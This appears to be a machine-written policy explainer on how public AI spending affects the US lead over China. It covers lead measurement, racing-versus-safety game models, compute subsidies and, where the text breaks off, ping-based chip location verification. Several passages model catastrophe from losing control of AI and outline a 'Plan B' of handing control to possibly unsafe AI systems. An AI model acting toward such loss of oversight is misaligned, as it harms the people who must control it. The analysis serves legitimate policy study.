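# Public AI investments that extend a national lead: which ones add risk and which do not

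## What a national AI lead is and how public spending changes it

A national AI lead is the number of months by which one country's best artificial intelligence (AI) models are ahead of a rival's. If a Chinese company releases a model in June that performs about as well as an American model from the previous December, the United States leads by six months. Nearly all the evidence concerns these two countries, whose companies build most of the world's strongest models.

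A government that wants a longer lead in AI can use public money to subsidise chip factories, fund research, train engineers, protect AI companies from spies or hire inspectors to catch chip smugglers. Advocates usually argue that extra months would let a country make powerful systems safe before a rival builds equivalent ones, though not everyone accepts this. Even spending that succeeds in extending the lead may bring dangerous systems sooner, give the rival part of the benefit, provoke retaliation or create new weaknesses at home. Weighing these effects requires a way to measure the lead and an explanation of what changes it.

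### Measuring the lead in months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Its method comes from exam statistics. When CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks). Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

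p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then plots each model's ability against its release date and measures the lead as how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the lead at about eight months.

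Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark scores into a single index in a similar way. In data running to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored about 145 on the index in late July 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come within a point of that four months earlier, at the end of March. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for the Alibaba score runs from about 142 to 148. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so three points are worth about two and a half months, and any estimate based on a single model could be off by that much in either direction.

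### The latest figures and why they disagree

A common starting point is an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that the American lead was about 8 months of capability, and that the United States had about 10 times China's computing power and 50 to 100 times its production of computing power.

Other estimates of the U.S. lead from the second half of 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times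 article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that by late September Western experts generally put it at around six months. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI fixed its own set of tests in advance and included some that nobody outside the agency could train on. The gap between V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied widely by test. V4 scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of school olympiad problems, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages.

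Kimi K3 followed the same pattern. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). When British and American government testers had K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

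The lag also varies with the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June 2026 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, but matched one from February 2026 on cybersecurity, a lag of four months. The measured gap also depends on timing, since it is narrowest just after a strong Chinese release and widens again when an American company releases a better model. For example, Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index in the autumn (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

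Reports that the gap has nearly vanished often use percentages instead of months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, cited Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured a gap of 10 to 15% over the previous year. These figures do not convert into months. When two models both score close to 100% on an easy test, the gap between their scores is small no matter how long the weaker one took to reach its score.

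Comparisons of "open" and "closed" models do not measure a national lead. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download with models whose weights companies keep private, whatever the country. CAISI's charts plot models that the public can use, but American companies also run stronger ones internally, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger than the measured one. For 2026, tests by parties that don't sell models are consistent with a lead of roughly four to eight months.

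### Compute owned and compute produced

Some analysts prefer to measure the lead by compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models. In spring 2025, RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that China would match American models within the year and recommended watching total compute instead. China did not catch up on Epoch's index. The advice still has some merit, since a stock of chips changes more slowly than a ranking of models.

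IFP's tenfold figure is less solid than it looks, because its only support is a reference to forthcoming work. Epoch's new map of chip shipments provides a comparison. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven. The two figures need not conflict, because a count by location leaves out the chips that American and Chinese companies use in third countries.

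Export controls help explain why the advantage in production is 50- to 100-fold while the advantage in access is only tenfold. These controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or allow it only under a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another Commerce Department agency, runs the American ones. For AI, they cover finished chips and the machines used to make them. IFP attributes the large production advantage to the controls on machines. The 50- to 100-fold figure makes sense only if chips designed by American firms count as American wherever they are made.

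IFP argues that there are four reasons why China gets more compute than it makes. The US government has approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in others. The US government does not enforce its rules against foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies. Chinese companies can also legally rent the best American chips over the internet from data centres abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

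A rough calculation shows why a tenfold advantage buys months and not years. Suppose that both countries use equally good methods and that the leader has R times as much compute. Suppose also that in each country "effective compute", meaning the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows by a factor g every year. The rival then reaches the leader's present level after

L = 12 × ln R / ln g months.

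IFP thinks that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, and Epoch finds that additions of new computing capacity grow about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying these gives g = 25, and with R = 10 the lead is 8.6 months. This is close to the measured lead partly by luck, since both growth rates are rough and the formula leaves out copying. For a lead built on compute, each further tenfold advantage adds the same number of months, so a hundredfold advantage would give about 17 months. IFP similarly expects tighter controls, which could raise the ratio well above 100, to add only "several months". If progress speeds up in both countries, the same ratio gives a shorter lead. With g = 100, a tenfold advantage gives six months.

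### The other inputs

Besides compute, a lead depends on algorithms (the methods for building and training models), data and people. Public spending can add to any of these, but it lengthens the lead only when it helps the leading country more than its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this condition to companies with about a tenth of their competitors' compute, which include most Chinese developers.

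The poorer side has a strong reason to develop more efficient algorithms, but researchers need compute to test ideas, and experiments take most of the compute that AI companies use. Some inventions also save more at larger scale, which favours whoever has more chips. Developers can copy new methods quickly. After OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, several other developers followed within months. Both sides can copy, because American companies read Chinese papers too. According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

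The clearest exception is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It mainly helps the side that is behind. IFP quotes an industry estimate that ending distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. Epoch's essay ends with a guess that distillation considerably narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it.

These channels also affect how useful a lead is. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. They consider it more useful to ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A measured lead of eight months is compatible with different answers. If much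 of China's progress comes from American models, that progress would slow too, and the lead might last longer than eight months. If China's progress is mostly homegrown, the lead would run out in eight months.

### Speeding up at home and slowing a rival

A country can lengthen its lead by moving faster or by slowing its rival. Either can extend the lead by the same amount, but they have very different effects on the time left to prepare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain level of capability is dangerous, for instance because a model at that level could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Without any new programme, the home country will reach that level in 24 months and the rival in 32.

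| Programme | Home country reaches the level | Rival reaches the level | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 24 | month 32 | 8 months |
| Brings both countries forward by six months | month 18 | month 26 | 8 months |
| Brings the home country forward by six months, the rival by four | month 18 | month 28 | 10 months |
| Brings only the home country forward by six months | month 18 | month 32 | 14 months |
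| Sets only the rival back by six months | month 24 | month 38 | 14 months |

The programme that speeds up both countries does not extend the lead. It brings the first dangerous system forward from month 24 to month 18, so hospitals, software companies and everyone else who has to prepare for it have six months less to do so. A government could fund such a programme in good faith and see its own models improve on schedule, but it would have to compare them with the rival's to discover that its lead had not grown.

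If a programme speeds up the home country by *a* months and the rival by *b* months, the lead changes by *a* − *b* months. The fraction *b*/*a* is the leakage, the share of the benefit that goes to the rival. In the third row of the table, the leakage is two thirds, so six months of acceleration add two months to the lead.

The last two rows give the same lead of 14 months, but they are not equally good if the home country wants to use the extra six months for caution. If it gained them by speeding up, it can pause for six months and reach the dangerous level in month 24 with a lead of eight months, just as it would have without the programme. There may still be some gain, because researchers could use the pause to study more advanced systems than they would otherwise have had. If it gained them by slowing the rival, it can pause until month 30 and still reach the level eight months ahead.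 This is the main argument for preferring measures that slow a rival, and it holds only if the rival does not respond by building a stronger industry of its own.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed "differential technological development". He doubted that governments could permanently block a dangerous technology that many groups had reasons to build, but he thought they could delay harmful applications and speed up protective ones. Vaccines and sensors, for example, would then exist before new biological weapons did.

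Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funding in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They asked funders to consider how technologies interact and distinguished three kinds of technology that lower risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies protect against its effects, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk.

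Neither work is about nations, and comparing technologies can lead to a different conclusion than comparing countries. For example, a method that makes AI systems more reliable may leak completely to a rival and add nothing to either country's lead, but still make both countries safer.

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a blog post by Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), combines the two comparisons. It addresses the worry that American regulation would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Stein-Perlman argued that only some rules would do this. Strict limits on large training runs would slow the United States. Export controls, security standards and limits on publishing research would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Incident reporting, legal liability and safety features in hardware would hardly affect speed. Stein-Perlman guessed that the government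 should pursue measures in the last two groups and avoid slowing the leading American companies much. The post also lists considerations that bear on this conclusion, including how much American progress speeds up Chinese progress and whether a country that uses up its lead now will need it later. Public spending can be sorted the same way, with an added category for subsidies that speed up the home country.

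IFP arrived at its own test in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. The institute replied with 23 proposals, seven of them meant to extend the American lead, and with five criteria that each should satisfy. A measure should:

1. target only those AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
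2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, or speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI research never becomes automated and the risks never appear;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

### Low regret and no downside

The third criterion describes what policy analysts call a low-regret policy, one that is worth its cost even if the danger it was meant to address never appears. Repairing a leaky roof before a forecast storm is an example. The idea suits AI policy because people who disagree about the danger can still support the same measure.

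A low-regret measure can still have a downside. The test is whether the money would be wasted if the danger never appeared, and a measure that passes could still make matters worse if the danger is real. One of IFP's seven proposals for the lead concerns electricity supply. Data centres need a great deal of power, so the institute wants Congress to speed up the building of power plants and transmission lines. The regret is low because households and factories could use a better grid whatever becomes of AI. But if automated AI research is as dangerous as the letter's signatories fear, more power for American data centres would also bring that research forward. None of the five criteria directly covers this risk or how a rival will react.

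An investment that claims to have no downside therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Does it help the home country more than the rival? A programme that moves both equally does nothing for the lead, however well it works.
2. Does it bring dangerous capabilities sooner? Spending that speeds up the home country usually does, and the months of preparation lost count against the months of lead gained.
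3. How much of the benefit leaks to the rival, through published work, stolen files, smuggled goods or people who move? Leakage matters less where the benefit is safety.
4. What does it provoke or weaken? The rival may retaliate or build its own supply, and the measure may leave the home country with a new point of failure.

Electricity does well on the first question because little of it can leak abroad, although the models trained with it can. It does badly on the second question. The fourth has no settled answer. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has little need to respond, but a large majority of Americans told Gallup that they oppose an AI data centre in their area.

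## Whether a longer lead makes AI development safer

The usual argument for a longer lead is that a country could use the extra months to make its systems safe. This assumes that the lead gives the country time to spare, that the country spends this time on safety rather than on getting further ahead, and that its rival does not respond to being behind by taking risks that cancel the gain.

No country has yet used up an AI lead in this way, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. These models help show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and small changes in those assumptions often reverse it. They cannot predict what governments will do.

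### How much time a lead provides

A country that is six months ahead might expect to lose its lead six months after it halts. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that it could take longer, because a rival that relies partly on copying has less and less to copy as it closes in. In the model, the rival gains on a halted leader at the speed a + δG, where a is the speed of the rival's own research, G is the remaining gap in capability and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Starting from a gap G₀, the rival catches up after

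T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader halts. If u is close to zero, the leader stays ahead for about the length of its lead after halting. If u is about 3.9, which means copying supplies 80% of the rival's progress, the leader stays ahead for twice the length of its lead, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause.

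The 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both this figure and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, and calculated how much copying the two figures imply. A rival that copies less catches up sooner during a pause. If it were six months behind and had kept pace entirely through its own research, the pause could last only six months, or 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader. Tilmanr and Schaeffer's distinction between homegrown and derived Chinese capabilities is therefore important, because the length of a safe pause could differ by a factor of two or more depending on the mix.

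The leader can slow down instead of stopping. As long as it moves at least as fast as the rival's own research, the rival never overtakes it, because copying cannot take a developer past the model it copies. Slowing the rival also gives the leader more time. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of copying lengthens the longest possible pause from 12 months to 15.2, and slowing the rival's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

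Abiri (2025), a law professor, rejects the first premise in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that leads disappear too quickly to be worth any sacrifice. By Epoch AI's count, however, the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, which suggests that a lead can persist while rivals catch up with one model after another. Abiri's argument is stronger for any single capability, because a leader that holds back a dangerous model protects the world from it only until a rival builds its own.

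### Whether the leader spends the time on safety

How the leader uses a pause may matter more than the pause itself. Gan's simulations cover the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, again using a figure from the AI Futures Project, that a single leader going at full speed would have a 75% chance of losing control of its AI or causing a similar catastrophe. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, but the differences between them are informative. In each row of the table, the rival races at full speed.

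| What the leader does | Catastrophe risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Catastrophe risk if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Does not pause, but gives a quarter of its compute to safety | 57% | 99% |

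A pause without safety research achieves little, and a leader does better by putting more compute into safety without pausing. The low figures in the middle column depend on the leader's arrival ending the danger from both countries, for example because its AI can defend everyone against the rival's. Gan states this assumption explicitly. The last column is a problem for the whole argument because, without that assumption, the leader makes its own system safe and the rival causes the catastrophe later. The 94% falls to 47% if the rival adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, so leakage helps in this case.

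The best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), is built so that a leader spends its extra time on safety. Teams differ in capability c, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

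Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Staying behind is better as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader can afford

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

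With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the risk to 20%. A programme that increased both the lead and the enmity by a fifth would leave the risk unchanged, so provocation matters even when safety is the only goal.

The leader in this model gains nothing from being more capable than it needs to be to win, so it has no other use for its lead. Real companies and governments do gain from extra capability. A national lead also belongs to several competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such companies, each of which gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. They get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their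 joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and reduce that chance to about 4%. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its competitors slow only part of the way.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A binding rule could be too strict. In Gan's two-country model, if companies followed the common rule that would be best without foreign competition, the rival would overtake them after about 14 months.

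Public money may make this domestic race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises existential risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

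### A leader that can pause and a follower that keeps racing

In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety measures improve at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of the safety measures, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises by v for each unit of its own capability and falls by w for each unit of its rival's.

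The outcome depends on the effective hazard h, a single rate that sums up how dangerous an unending race would be.

- If h is below (1 − g)(v − w), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(v − w) and (1 − g)v, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)v, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

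With v = 2, w = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

When restraint prevails, the follower still races at full speed until it catches up. The leader may run ahead for a while, but then it pauses until either the safety measures or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they both hold back. The leader therefore uses up its whole lead on safety, as the second premise requires.

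The leader holds back only because it expects the follower to stop too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that holds back against a rival who will never stop earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, while one that races earns 0.3448. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep a leader racing if it cares only about profit. The leader also keeps racing if safety is far behind, because a pause would then last too long. A firm that also weighed the harm a disaster does to everyone else would be more willing to stop. The players are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

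The two models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know how far apart they are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 face a 50% risk of disaster if neither knows either team's capability, and 67% if both know both. The risk is higher with information because a team that is close behind knows it could win by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Their model seems closer to a competition that lasts for years, in which each side can respond to the other.

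### Compute subsidies and the safety tax

Neither of these models includes the cost of compute, so they cannot show directly what a subsidy would do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each player buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The results are

p = B · Xp^β and s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ).

Here p is the performance of the player's AI and s is its safety. Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute that go into each. B and A measure how productively the player turns compute into performance and safety. The exponents β and α describe the returns to scale. With β = 0.5, for example, four times as much compute doubles performance. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety, and with θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety. A high θ means a high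 safety tax, which is the performance or time a developer gives up to make a system safe.

A player's safety, s, is the odds that it causes no disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. Each player's chance of coming first equals its share of total performance, which is pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂) with two players. The winner receives a prize if no disaster occurs, and every player bears a loss if one does. In the main version of the model, any player can cause the disaster. In another version, only the winner can.

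The first result follows from substituting one equation into the other:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ).

If a player multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c, its safety, s, is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies s by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, if θ = 1.5, and by 2^(0.25), or about 1.19, if θ = 0.5. A player that started with a 20% risk of causing a disaster would end up at about 23% with θ = 1.5 and 17% with θ = 0.5. To keep its safety constant with θ = 1.5, it would have to multiply its safety compute by 2.8 each time it doubled its performance compute.

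When the players are identical, cheaper compute for everyone therefore makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Nobody knows which case applies to advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models grow similarly with model size, but they acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales than on performance.

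Subsidizing a single player's compute can raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. If the player's compute becomes cheap enough, the risk of disaster falls towards zero, because its competitors practically can't compete and it can stop worrying about performance and spend its compute on safety. A small subsidy can reduce safety because the competitors are still in the race. Unless θ is low, safety falls as the subsidy grows before it starts to rise. This suggests that making compute more expensive for one player, as export controls do, could improve safety over the range where a larger subsidy would reduce it.

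Jensen and colleagues also asked whom to subsidise when a subsidy halves the price of compute and the leader is twice as productive as its competitor. If the safety tax is moderately high, subsidising only the leader is best. If the tax is very high, giving no subsidy is best, and subsidising only the leader is second best. If the tax is low and any player can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is worse than subsidising its competitor, because the wider gap leads the weaker player to cut corners.

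Supporters of an American lead often add that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. In the model, the difference would have to be large for this argument to hold. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a player that takes safety far more seriously than its competitor does more good than giving the competitor the same subsidy. Subsidising a player that is only somewhat more careful can make a disaster more likely, because the competitor neglects safety to keep up and the careful player's additional spending does not make up for it.

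These findings come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so they are not mathematical proofs. The reassuring result about very large subsidies also holds only if the prize is fixed. If the leader values performance beyond winning the prize, for instance because better AI brings growth or military strength, it has a reason to keep raising performance after its competitors have dropped out. A lead of four to eight months over a rival that keeps releasing strong models is also far from the point where competitors cannot compete, so the findings about small subsidies seem more relevant to the programmes that governments are considering.

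### How the side that is behind responds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment with 338 people. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant's company to develop a technology. In every round, both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other company chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if it chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

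The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the company's share of Unsafe choices. For a company that had chosen Unsafe every time, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a standard test of risk preferences did not predict their choices. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered the hypotheses that the higher maximum risk would lead to fewer Unsafe choices and that participants' general attitude to risk would predict what they chose.

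The researchers then explored the data for other patterns. In a level race, participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was ahead and higher for each step behind. Being ahead seemed to make people more careful, which supports the second premise, and falling behind seemed to make them less careful, which counts against the third.

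This is weak evidence. The effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). The effect also appears to reverse for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, who were more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment. A setback in the game also hurt only the company that suffered it, while an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

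Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a shared disaster. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. In the model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

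C ≥ (W / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · Q − 1.

W is the advantage of winning, and it equals 1 if the winner takes everything. σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and Q is the probability that the rival would win if both paused. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values in one of the paper's examples, the threshold on the right-hand side is about 5.2Q − 1. If the two states are equal, Q is 0.5 and both have a threshold of 1.6. If one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, Q is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard. The leader's threshold falls below zero, so it is willing to match a pause whatever harm a catastrophe would do. The laggard's threshold rises to 3.6.

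A similar condition covers a state whose rival races. Putting the same values into both conditions gives these outcomes:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal rivals | One state has a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

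In this example, a lead reduces risk if the states would otherwise both race. When the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard wins about 38% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% when both race. But equal rivals who trusted each other enough to pause would face no risk, and at C = 3 the lead rules out that outcome. Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% figure based on expert surveys, and the states choose only once, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

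### Using up a lead or refusing to pursue one

The AI Futures Project uses the name "Plan B" for a strategy of building a lead and then "burning" it on safety. Marsh describes the strategy in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that does not state the group's official position. The United States would build a lead of at least a year and develop the most capable AI systems it could still control. It would then use up the lead by having those systems research how to make more powerful ones safe. It would cooperate with willing developers and sabotage the others, including Chinese projects.

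A year is longer than the measured American lead, but if Gan's assumption about copying is right, a six-month lead would allow a year of research. The harder problem is how Plan B ends. Marsh lists four possibilities: the United States uses a decisive advantage to impose its will on China; the United States hands control to AI systems that may not be safe; China sees what is coming and escalates towards war; or the two countries reach an agreement later, under worse conditions. For these reasons Marsh much prefers "Plan A", an international agreement to slow down, and prefers Plan B only to leaving the race to companies.

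Others believe that pursuing a lead is itself dangerous. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the competition has no point at which a leader has won and can relax. The leader's advances can also help its rival even when the details stay secret. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned that the approach worked and knew where to invest. A state might also attack first if it expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it.

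Merely believing in a race could also do harm. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Investment theory normally predicts that people wait when uncertainty is high. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains why the United States and China are accelerating instead, modelling their competition as a game of preemption in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

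Abiri's main objection is to the belief that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief assumes that leads last, that rules slow innovation substantially and that speed makes a country more secure, and Abiri disputes all three. A government that gains months by abandoning safety oversight loses some of the safety those months were supposed to provide. The objection has much less force against investments that leave safety rules alone, such as better protection against theft. Arbel and Tokson likewise accept that a lead is worth having at the margin and that governments can do a good deal to protect it.

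Some safety rules don't help while a rival is racing. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when there is no rival, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% when there is one. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival catches up then. A rule that reserves a quarter of compute for safety and limits capability research to 5% from the start lowers the total risk to 41%.

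The two camps also disagree about how a longer lead would affect the chance of an agreement. Marsh is unsure whether it would raise or lower that chance. If the United States wants an agreement and China is stalling, a longer American lead could persuade China to negotiate. If both already want one, a longer lead could make racing more attractive to the United States and an agreement less likely.

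According to Gan, a lead also gives a country time to respond if the other side secretly breaks a pause. Using assumed values for what each side stands to gain, Gan calculates that both countries would support a pause until month 18.9 if the follower was six months behind and relied heavily on copying. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and did not need to copy, the two countries could not agree to a pause without cheaper monitoring. But the follower also needs a reason to stay in the agreement. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and support for the pause would last only until month 10.8.

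## Chip location verification: how it works and what it can prove

Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Buyers in third countries can evade US export controls by reselling chips to China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot reliably track where chips end up after the first export.

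A system that closed this gap would add to the American lead by slowing China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the same checks could also help monitor future international agreements on AI, which would need the kind of monitoring required in Gan's model. Both uses depend on how much a check can prove about a chip owner who has something to hide.

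### How a reply time becomes a distance

The best-known proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set it out in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. People call the method delay-based or ping-based verification, a ping being a short message that tests how quickly a machine replies. One check has four steps:

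1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
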